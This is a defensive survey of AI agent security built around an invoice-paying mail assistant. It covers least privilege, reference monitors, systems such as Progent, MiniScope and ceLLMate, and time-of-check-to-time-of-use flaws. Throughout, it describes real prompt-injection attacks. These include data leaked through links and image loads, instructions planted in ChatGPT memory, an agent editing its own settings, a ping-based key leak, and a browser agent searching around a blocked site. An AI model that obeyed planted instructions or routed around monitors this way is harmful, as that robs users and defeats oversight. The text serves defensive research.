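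Output is harder to check when its format supports more than plain text. An answer may contain formatting codes, links or scripts and may appear in a browser, a terminal or a mail program, each with its own rules. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the model put private data into a link as invisible characters, and the data went to the attacker when the user clicked the link. A filter can strip invisible characters, but it can't rely on a complete list of safe web addresses because nobody can compile one.

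### Whether robust models will be enough

Some evidence supports the view that training will solve most of this problem. Wallace and colleagues describe a cycle in which each more robust model gives the attacking model better practice, and the stronger attacker then produces harder attacks for training the next model. Research on image recognition lends this some support. Nasr and colleagues recount that training against a fixed set of attacks failed there, and that meaningful robustness came only from searching for new attacks during training, as OpenAI's method does. However, that robustness covered only the kinds of attack included in the search. GPT-Red trains mostly on attackers who alter one tool result or a few files, and people attacking real agents will not limit themselves to those methods.

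*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that better models can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering work and can stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks. It still argues for treating the model as untrusted. Instructions in natural language depend on context, so a model that has to infer what its user authorised will sometimes infer wrongly. Researchers have also built attacks that get past both a model and a second model guarding it. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The tests so far are consistent with this, but breaking existing defences doesn't prove that every future one will fail.

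How much this disagreement matters depends on what the agent can do. A user may reasonably accept a model that fails once in 200 hostile attempts if it only summarises mail, but that rate is hard to accept if it can empty a bank account, since strangers can test it just by sending an email. David C advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For payments, the case for treating the model as untrusted seems stronger to the extent that it doesn't depend on how well models can be trained to resist attacks. Even a model that never obeyed a stranger's instructions could pay the wrong account, because it has to get the account number from somebody's email.

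## Least privilege: limiting what the agent can do for each task

Least privilege can limit the damage after every check on the text has failed, because a manipulated agent can misuse only the permissions it has. It is difficult to work out which permissions each request needs, and in the invoice case the agent must still be able to pay somebody.

### What a privilege consists of

The most obvious limit is on which tools the agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds finer controls: whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments a call may contain, how much of the tool's output the model receives, and how much authority an agent may pass to a sub-agent. For the mail assistant, the tool list determines whether it can make transfers at all, and limits on arguments determine who can receive them and how much it can send. Limits on data could hide every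 message unrelated to the supplier.

Developers often restrict only which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that they controlled access to tools but did not, by default, authorise individual calls with their arguments.

The agent's credentials also matter. If the agent can run commands and holds a token that gives full access to the user's mailbox, removing its "delete" tool offers little protection, because a short script could use the same token to delete mail. The mail server would refuse the request if the agent held a token that didn't permit deletion.

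Least privilege also applies to the servers an agent can contact. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which an attacker used a planted document to write instructions into the app's long-term memory. The app then repeatedly loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server, sending the user's conversations in the image's address. The app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. A short list of permitted servers would have blocked the leak even after the attacker had corrupted the memory.

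Least privilege also applies to how long a permission lasts. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping privilege minimal over a permission's lifetime. If the assistant can still pay the supplier after it has paid the invoice, it has more privilege than it needs, even if a monitor checks every later call correctly.

### Permissions that follow the task

A developer cannot list an agent's permissions in advance the way a phone app's developer can. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example from GitLab, a website where programmers store code and discuss numbered "issues". A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. A fixed permission to use GitLab would cover every project the user can reach, and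 even a fixed permission to comment would cover every issue.

Then the user asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent still needs the page but no longer needs the comment box, so the policy should change. By now the agent's context also contains text from the page, which a stranger may have written. If the system derives the new permissions from the whole context, a planted comment can influence them. Clearing the context and restarting from the new request is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. A good summary might also have to cover another issue that 745 depends on, which the agent can discover only by reading the page.

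Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages that allow formal reasoning, so that a system can work out how each new policy changes the agent's total privilege. A simpler approach is to limit the agent's authority before it reads anything. In CapScope, a system for coding agents from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software around the model turns a prediction of what the task needs into a limit for the whole task. No repository text or tool output is available at that point, so an attacker's text cannot influence the limit. Sub-agents can derive authority only from within it. However, the limit may be too low if the task grows, for example if issue 745 leads to a second issue.

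### A policy for the invoice

Suppose the user has paid the paper supplier before, so the bank has the supplier's account among its saved payees. Before the agent opens any mail, the system could look up that account and set this policy:

```
allow   search_mail, open_message, open_attachment
allow   transfer   when  account = SAVED_SUPPLIER_ACCOUNT
                   and   0 < amount <= 500 EUR
                   and   transfers_made = 0
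refuse  everything else
```

In a normal run, the agent finds the genuine invoice and requests a transfer of 480 euros to the saved account. The reference monitor finds the rule for transfers and checks its conditions. The account matches, 480 is within the limit, and the agent has made no transfer so far. The monitor runs the call and sets the counter to 1, so a second transfer would fail.

In another run, the agent reads the attacker's email first and requests a transfer of 480 euros to the attacker's account. The amount and the counter satisfy the rule, but the account doesn't. No other rule allows transfers, so the monitor refuses the call and returns an error. The agent can then keep looking for the invoice. A call to forward the mailbox fails sooner, because no rule allows the tool for sending mail.

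An attacker could still make the agent pay the supplier 500 euros instead of 480, though the attacker would not profit from it. The policy can also block a payment the user wants, for example if the supplier really has changed banks. Somebody has to choose the payee and the limit. Few users would write such rules for every request, so researchers have built systems that produce them.

### Progent: a model writes the rules and a solver compares them

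*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules much like those above. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. For every call, ordinary code tests the "forbid" rules for that tool and then the "allow" rules. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. Each condition applies to a single call, so Progent has no direct equivalent of the counter in the invoice policy, though it could get the same effect by removing the transfer rule after the first payment.

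The policy can change during a task. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The model writes the first policy using only the request and the list of tools, and this policy allows only a search for that email. The to-do list asks the agent to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the three additional tools the agent needs. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting Slack messages to that recipient. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and a model fooled by it might propose allowing the tool for sending mail.

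Progent decides which proposals to apply automatically by comparing the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If there is none, Progent treats the change as a narrowing and applies it. If there is one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. For example, lowering the invoice limit from 500 to 480 euros is a narrowing, but raising it to 600 is an expansion because the new policy would allow a payment of 550. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls cannot grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

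Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The paper's charts show utility close to that of the undefended agent on both benchmarks.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. This is a severe setting, but it also means monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the 1.0% attack rate, which was low because GPT-4o wrote sensible policies. Even the first policy, without later updates, reduced attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Denying all expansions gave a lower attack rate than approving them all. With a human reviewer, no attack succeeded, but the experiment assumed the reviewer would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. A user looking at two unfamiliar account numbers may not be able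 to do that. Reviewing would at least not take long, since only 6% of proposed updates were expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output may cause the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver reveals such a relaxation, but an approver can still accept it. Shi and colleagues tested planted text that told the policy writer to permit the attacker's tools, and also tested an automated search for working attacks. Both raised the attack success rate only slightly. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

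Progent also helps models that already resist injection fairly well. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps language models out of the policy decision. It starts from permissions that online services already publish through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account without their password. The service gives the program a token with one or more "scopes", each covering certain operations. In the paper's data, Gmail has 79 operations and 10 scopes.

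The agent submits its planned calls, and MiniScope computes the smallest set of scopes that covers them. Picking the narrowest scope for each call can allow more operations than necessary, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. Suppose the narrowest scope for one call allows four operations, the narrowest for another allows five different ones, and a third scope covers both calls but allows only seven operations. The two narrowest scopes together would allow nine operations, two more than the third scope alone.

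MiniScope treats this as an optimisation problem. It chooses the set of scopes that minimises the sum of cost(v) · x_v, where x_v is 1 if scope v is in the set and 0 if not, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope allows. Each planned call must fall under at least one chosen scope. A developer could substitute another measure for cost(v).

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. A task may have no single least privilege. If an agent needs an invoice that is in both the mailbox and a shared folder, access to either is enough, and neither permission includes the other. Someone then has to judge whether the mailbox or the folder is more sensitive.

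When a plan needs new scopes, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. The agent never holds the real credentials. It attaches a session token to each call, and MiniScope checks the call and adds the credentials before the call reaches the service. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The changed plan requires full access to Gmail, so the user sees an unexpected request for deletion rights and can refuse it.

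Zhu and colleagues measured delay, user effort and how narrow the permissions were, but not how often attacks succeeded. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Even at the low end, many people would probably stop reading the prompts.

MiniScope also can't restrict actions more finely than the available scopes do. If planted text makes the agent call the same tool with different arguments, the call stays within the permission the user has granted, and Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantees. If a bank offered a single scope for making payments, MiniScope would allow the 480-euro payment whether it went to the supplier or the attacker.

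### AgentSandbox: an agent that knows little and ends with the task

AgentSandbox, a conceptual framework from Zhang and colleagues, mainly limits the information an agent receives. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile, which may include card numbers, contacts and dietary preferences, and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates an ephemeral agent that starts with no personal information, and a component called the data minimizer decides what to release to it. If the user is planning a trip to Paris, the ephemeral agent might receive travel dates and a budget but no medical history. If a release seems too risky for its usefulness, the system can ask the user to justify it.

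A firewall checks everything the ephemeral agent exchanges with outside services against fixed formats and rules. Another filter checks the ephemeral agent's results before they reach the persistent agent. When the task ends, the system shuts down the ephemeral agent, which also removes any instructions planted in its context.

The data-sharing policies are prompts that the system revises after tasks, using a score that rewards both task completion and privacy. Users don't have to write rules, but the system has to learn which data is necessary. It has no counterpart to Progent's solver, and the firewall's fixed rules are meant to catch its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that AgentSandbox maintains high utility with and without attacks and substantially reduces privacy risks. In the invoice case, it could keep most of the user's data away from the agent that reads the mail, but some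 component would still need the authority to pay.

### From a sentence to a policy

A program can enforce a formal policy exactly, but deriving the right policy from a user's request is an unsolved problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "mutual entailment" as the standard a solution would have to meet. For a natural-language request N and a formal policy P, this means that in every state the system can reach, P allows an action exactly when N authorises it. An attacker could exploit a policy that allows more than N authorises, and the agent may fail at its task if P refuses something N authorises. Either error is easy to avoid alone, by refusing everything or allowing everything.

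Progent's solver can prove that one policy contains another because both have exact meanings. It cannot compare a policy with "find the invoice from the paper supplier and pay it", because that request doesn't specify what is allowed in every situation. If there are two open invoices, a late fee, or an invoice that directs payment to a debt collector, careful people might disagree about what the user has authorised. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that any automatic procedure for judging whether a request and a policy entail each other will be probabilistic.

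The paper splits the difficulty into three research problems. The first is grounding, which means tying the words in a request to things a program can look up. "The supplier" has to correspond to a record, and "sensitive data" to a definite set of files. The second is checkability. If requests or policies had a restricted form, such as a payment form with fields for the payee and the maximum amount, comparing the two might become reliable enough to be useful. The third is synthesis, which means finding a way to translate requests into policies that limits how far the policy can diverge from the request and can update the policy when the request changes, as it does in the GitLab example.

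Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence of how far models are from this by testing them on a much easier task. They gave five models the exact plan of calls and a table of which scopes allow which operations, and asked for the smallest set of scopes that would suffice for the plan. The task was unambiguous, and MiniScope could compute the answer. The three proprietary models matched that answer 70 to 83% of the time, and the two open models 20 to 34%. When plans involved several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed on average 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and those chosen by Qwen3-30B, an open model, allowed 2.19 times as many. Writing a policy from a user's request is harder because the model also has to guess the plan.

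Even the user's request may contain text that someone else wrote. Shi and colleagues assume the request is harmless, but people paste emails and web pages into their prompts. Zhu and colleagues therefore trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader permissions than the user intended. It also says the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

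### How much privilege agents have now

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes at least six of eleven real attacks on agents partly to a failure of least privilege. Zhu and colleagues looked for excess permissions in the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They compared how many operations each connector could perform with how many it could perform under the narrowest scopes that supported its tools.

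| Service | ChatGPT: granted | ChatGPT: minimum | Claude: granted | Claude: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission to change and delete mail, although it advertised only reading. These figures date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the permissions since. The figures also understate the problem, because the minimum in the table covers everything a connector can do, and any single task would need less.

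The same problem arises with Skills, add-on packages of instructions and code that users can install to teach an agent new tasks. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of the 68,312 Skills it examined, nearly one in ten, took actions beyond what the user's task required. Constraining those actions reduced the number of cases that occurred in use by about 89%, while agents could still complete legitimate tasks.

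*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) studies OpenClaw and two related agents, which run continuously on the user's computer with access to files, passwords and outside services. Plugins, which run as code inside the agent's process, and skills both inherit all of the agent's rights when they load. The researchers put uniquely marked credentials in the agent's workspace, ran 406 attack tasks and checked whether the marks appeared in messages, logs or other places where they didn't belong.

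Overall attack success rates ranged from 20 to 70% across 15 combinations of agent and model. Malicious Plugins succeeded every time on every platform without added defences, with every model. A Plugin's code runs with the agent's rights, without having to manipulate the model first. SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, reduced the overall success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by omitting features such as loading Plugins bundled with Skills. These attacks require a victim to install something, which is harder to achieve than sending an email, but Niu and colleagues cite counts of more than 1,184 malicious Skills in OpenClaw's official marketplace.

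### Forbidding combinations of powers

A developer who cannot write a policy for every task can still forbid certain combinations of capabilities. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, described the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker can then plant text that instructs the agent to collect the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three capabilities stops the theft.

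The trifecta concerns only data theft, but the invoice attacker wants money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, covers that case too. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The mail assistant needs all three because it reads strangers' mail, has access to a bank account and makes payments.

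Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data, for example by deleting files. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the second property also covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without that property can change things only where the changes don't affect the user's security, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also relabelled the pairs as "lower risk". The reply makes the rule more defensible, but developers must still decide which systems are sensitive. This is the same grounding problem that makes policies hard to write.

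Splitting the powers among several agents may not satisfy such a rule either. Suppose one agent reads mail and writes notes to a shared folder, and another reads the folder and makes payments. Each agent's permissions look harmless, but a planted email can trigger a payment through the notes. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such paths before deployment. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can communicate directly, as long as the span of resources involved reaches a threshold the organisation has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. This deliberately overstates the danger, because an attacker can't necessarily use every path. Parisel offers it as a way to find configurations that need closer review.

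### When the task needs what the attacker wants

Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop attacks that use only the privileges the user's task requires. They therefore left two attacks out of their AgentDojo tests, both of which persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. A booking assistant must be able to book hotels, and rules about tools or arguments cannot determine which hotel the user would have preferred.

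The invoice policy worked because the bank already had the supplier's account. With a new supplier, the system doesn't know the account number when it writes the policy. It could allow one transfer of up to 500 euros to any account and fill in the number once the agent has found it. Under Progent's rules, replacing "any account" with one particular account counts as narrowing the policy, so the change would take effect automatically. If the agent had found the attacker's email first, the policy would then allow the transfer only to the attacker's account.

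The system could instead start with no right to make transfers. Adding the account would then expand the system's permissions, so Progent would prompt the user for approval. But the user doesn't know the supplier's account number either, so they have nothing to check the account against.

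## Complete mediation: checking every action before it runs

Complete mediation requires the reference monitor to check every action. A rule that lets the mail assistant pay only the supplier's saved account fails if the assistant can reach the bank without a check. With agents, much of the difficulty is deciding where to put the monitor and finding every path around it.

### One transfer, step by step

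Under the invoice policy described earlier, the agent may make one transfer of up to 500 euros to the supplier's saved account. The model writes a tool call to transfer 480 euros to that account.

The runtime sends the call to the monitor instead of the bank. The monitor, not the agent, holds the bank credential, so the agent can't avoid the check by contacting the bank directly. The monitor checks the call against the tool's schema and the policy's rule for transfers, and allows it.

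The monitor adds the transfer to its count and sends the bank the same values it checked. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for such policies, counts an attempt as soon as the monitor allows it, even if nobody knows whether the tool succeeded. If the bank's confirmation is lost, the agent can't pay twice, but the user may have to find out whether the payment went through.

The bank's reply then crosses the same boundary in the other direction. It might include the account balance, which the agent doesn't need for this task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires checking responses too, because a permitted request can still return data the agent has no right to receive. Data-flow rules govern what the agent may do with data it has properly received.

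*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor that works this way for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. ARM is meant to satisfy three traditional requirements for a reference monitor. It is the only link between the model's software and the tool server, so every call passes through it. It runs in a separate process, so the agent can't change its rules. Its decisions come from four layers, any of which can refuse a call. Each layer has fixed behaviour, so people can analyse and test it separately.

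Every call passes through ARM only if ARM is installed as the agent's sole link to the tool server. An agent with a shell that can also reach the server can bypass it. Running the checker in a separate process is not standard. In OpenClaw, which Niu and colleagues tested, plugins share a process with the software that should be checking them.

Even a monitor with a mathematically verified core depends on software and data outside that core. *Agenra*'s core has machine-checked proofs, but its users still have to trust the compiler, the tool descriptions and the records used to apply the policy. If someone has altered the supplier's entry in the bank's list of payees, the monitor will follow its policy correctly and still approve a transfer to the wrong account.

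*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested an external monitor around an agent that manages files. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials the agent deleted no files outside its permitted scope. But in 31 of 42 confused-deputy trials, the agent still deleted files within that scope. The paper points out that such checks are deterministic, so the perfect scores confirm the code is correct but don't estimate how well the system would resist new attacks.

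### Where the monitor can sit

The invoice policy refers to a payee and an amount. Depending on where it sits in the system, a monitor may receive those values, or it may receive mouse clicks, file operations or encrypted bytes. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the terms of a policy and the events a monitor can observe.

| Position | What the monitor can check | What it misses |
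|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The tool's name and arguments, such as the payee and amount | What a tool does while it runs, such as starting other programs |
| Plan interpreter | The order of the steps and how results pass between them | Side effects inside tools, and the meaning of clicks |
| HTTP layer in the browser | Requests to websites, with the values in them | Local files and traffic that uses other protocols |
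| Operating system | Files, programs and connections, including those inside a tool | The payee and amount inside an encrypted connection |
| Outbound network proxy | The servers that programs contact | Local actions and, usually, the content of encrypted traffic |

A tool gateway suits the invoice case because the `transfer` tool names the payee and the amount. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a gateway that focuses on such arguments. It checks each recipient, file or server address against a statement of the user's intent and a rule about where the value came from. The researchers wrote 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source, as when an agent picks the wrong supplier from the user's own list of payees. A check on the source alone let all 50 through, while the gateway stopped them all.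 A stricter design also stopped all 50 but refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. The gateway's result depends on a correct statement of intent, so the problem of deriving a policy from the user's request remains.

A plan interpreter needs an agent that first writes a program for the whole task, as in CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss. The interpreter runs the program, and a checker can examine the sequence of steps instead of one call at a time. This adds a layer between the user's request and the agent's actions, but it assumes that the agent's tools have clear meanings.

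Monitors in the operating system can catch actions that a gateway never receives. If an agent asks to run a project's tests, a gateway receives only that command, although the test script might open a file of secret keys. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system for files and network connections. It can block one harmful call without stopping the rest of the tool, so the agent may still finish its task. A prepared profile covers some requests, and a language model judges whether the others are necessary and safe, which puts a model back into the trusted computing base.

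For the invoice, the operating system could detect that the agent had connected to the bank, but probably not whom it was paying. A network proxy has the same limitation, but it can stop the agent from contacting an unknown server. A gateway and a proxy work well together because the gateway can check the payee while the proxy blocks connections that no tool should need.

### Checking browser agents at the HTTP layer

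Some agents have no `transfer` tool and pay bills by clicking through the bank's website. A gateway in front of such an agent receives requests to click at certain coordinates. The same click may open a message on one page and delete one on another, and its effect can change with the size of the screen.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that even a simple prohibition fails at this level. When they blocked a browser agent from navigating directly to the discussion site Hacker News, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

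The ceLLMate system checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server. An order or a deletion usually takes effect only when such a request reaches the server, whatever sequence of clicks the agent uses. Adding a login key to a GitLab account, for example, sends a request of a known type to a known address. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that matches request patterns to names such as "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder" and specifies where to find values such as the total price. A policy can then allow "PlaceOrder" only when the total is at most 50 dollars. A model selects the policy from a prepared list, and the user confirms it. A browser extension then intercepts each request, looks up the action and applies the policy. On a bank's website, the sitemap could identify the request that submits a transfer, along with its payee and amount.

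Amazon's cart total appears on the page but not in the request that places the order, so ceLLMate copies it from the page while the agent is working. A limit on each order is easy to get around by placing two orders of 49 dollars each, so ceLLMate can also count matching requests, as the invoice policy counts transfers.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab with a sitemap of 51 operations. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out attacks directly, as a completely hijacked agent would, such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12. The user's tasks were only to comment on an issue or upvote it, so every attack needed an action that the policy didn't allow. The test confirms that the enforcement works, but an attacker could still influence what the agent writes in a permitted comment. The extension made a series of page visits take 7.25% longer with 100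 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300.

ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many websites use to send live updates, often in a format specific to the site. If a sitemap omits an action, only the browser's existing protections apply. ceLLMate's protection also depends on no other extension interfering with requests. Building the check into the browser would remove this dependence but would need the browser maker's cooperation. Website developers would have to write and maintain the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues think developers would do this because they already publish similar files for search engines and browser security.

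### Paths without a check

The attack on ChatGPT's macOS app planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. This worked because the app did not effectively check whether text entering the memory came from the user or from a stranger's document. The attack also used image loading, because the app did not check which servers it loaded images from. Developers can easily overlook this check because loading an image looks like part of displaying an answer. A check on memory writes would have kept the instructions out of later conversations.

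When planted text led Claude Code to leak secret keys, it checked the names of commands but not the hostname lookup that `ping` performs. A proxy that inspects only web requests might also have missed the lookup, because hostname lookups usually travel separately. A list of safe commands is a poor substitute for checking what leaves the machine, since many harmless-looking programs can contact a server.

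Terminal output is another such path, because the escape codes described earlier take effect as soon as a terminal displays them. Logs and stored files are others. Niu and colleagues had to watch nine output channels for their planted credentials. The agents they studied reload memory and configuration files every time they start and treat them as authoritative without checking for tampering.

An unchecked write can change the policy itself, so that every later check could work as designed and still allow an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Amp, a programming agent, in which planted text made the agent edit its own settings file. The attacker could add commands to the list that ran automatically, or add a server they controlled.

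The mail assistant could have a similar weakness if it keeps notes between tasks. While sorting mail on Monday, it might save a note that the paper supplier has changed banks, then use that note on Thursday to fill in the account number for a payment. A monitor that checks only transfers would not examine the note on Monday, so changes to stored payment details need their own check.

### When the world changes after the check

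Programmers call a related problem "time of check to time of use". In the traditional example, a program with high privileges checks that a user is allowed to open a file with a certain name, then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name refer to a different file, so the program opens a file it never checked.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this pattern in agents. They took the 66 AgentDojo user tasks that needed at least two tool calls and marked by hand those in which one call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. The 56 tasks they found contain opportunities for an attack, but the experiment didn't establish how often an attacker could exploit them.

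The defences had mixed results. Rewriting the user's request to avoid risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining two risky calls into one tool helped more, because the model no longer had to run between them. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

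Web pages make the problem worse because they can change while the model is deciding where to click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the vulnerability formally. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it, s_u its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

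The second condition matters because many changes are harmless. A new advertisement at the bottom of the page changes the page's state but not what the agent's click will do. If the advertisement instead covers the button, the same click opens the advertisement.

The researchers tested 10 open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. Some pages moved or covered a button, some changed a price or another value, and some let a one-time code expire. Seven agents failed in all 14 cases, and the other three failed in some. Those three selected page elements by identity instead of screen position, which protected them when the layout changed. It didn't protect them when a ticket's price rose from 500 to 700 dollars after the agent had decided to pay at most 600, because the button's identity hadn't changed.

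Jiang and colleagues then added a check just before each action to one of the agents. Their software records changes to the page while the model is working and cancels the action if it finds any. Without the check, every case produced a failure, and telling the model to watch for changes made no measurable difference. With the check, none of the 14 cases produced a failure in 10 runs each. The remaining gap between check and action was about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. A page could still change within that gap. Ordinary advertisements can also cause unnecessary cancellations. Removing the gap would require browsers to check a condition and carry out the action as a single operation, which they don't currently offer agents.

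The same precaution applies to the invoice. Suppose the monitor checks the supplier's saved account, and the agent then tells the bank to pay "the paper supplier". If somebody changes the saved account between the check and the payment, the bank will pay an account that the monitor never checked. Sending the bank the checked account number avoids this.

Sometimes the monitor lacks the information it needs when the agent requests an action. *Kairos* (2026) therefore lets the monitor hold an action and decide later, as well as allow or refuse it. A monitor that has to decide immediately can enforce only rules whose violation is already clear from the events so far, while one that can hold actions can enforce those rules and others. With a suitable rule, it could hold the 480-euro transfer until the agent had read the supplier's messages, then refuse it if they gave different account numbers.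 The monitor would have to tell the agent about the refusal, or the agent might report the invoice as paid.

### Approvals that outlast their reasons

The 1975 warning about reusing earlier check results concerned changes in authority. The text an agent reads can change its behaviour even if nobody's authority changes, so a decision that was reasonable before the agent opened a planted email may not be afterwards.

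*AgentBouncer* stores each decision by its language-model judge and reuses it for the rest of the run. The judge can also extend an approval to a parent resource, so that permission for one file covers everything in the same folder. These decisions last for only one run, so they can't affect later tasks, but an agent's purpose can change within a run. The agent might read a settings file for a good reason, then read it again because planted text instructs it to send the contents elsewhere. The stored approval would allow the second read, although sending the contents would need separate permission.

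A real attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, relied on a standing approval. The attacker planted text in a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, and the agent leaked secrets from the developer's files. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira connection or enabled a mode in which the agent ran with few confirmations. Either choice may be reasonable while only colleagues write tickets, but it stays in effect if a stranger writes one later.

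A stored approval is safer if it includes the facts that justified it. For the invoice, the approval would include the payee, the maximum amount and the task, and it would expire after one transfer. "Always allow transfers" includes none of these facts, so the monitor cannot detect when the reason for the approval no longer applies.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven real attacks by the principles they violated. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, it considers whether an attacker could tamper with the trusted computing base, whether information reached places it shouldn't, and whether the design accounted for human mistakes. Devin, which appears twice, is a programming agent, and Operator is OpenAI's browser agent.

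| Attack | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Secure information flow | Human weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: private data in a link | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Devin: files exposed on the internet | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| ChatGPT: instructions planted in memory | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Amp: agent edits its own settings | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| DeepSeek: account takeover | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
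| Command-line tools: terminal codes | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| ChatGPT Operator: personal data copied to another site | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Devin: leaked secrets | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Cursor: malicious Jira ticket | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Claude Code: leak through a name lookup | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| AI ClickFix: web page makes an agent run a command | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Total** | **6** | **2** | **3** | **11** | **2** |

The paper's prose and table don't fully agree. The prose lists least privilege as violated in the ChatGPT memory case, because the app could contact any server at any time, but that cell is blank in the table. For Cursor, the prose adds complete mediation and tamper resistance, which are also missing from the table. Including the violations listed only in the prose would raise the totals to seven for least privilege, three for tamper resistance and four for complete mediation.

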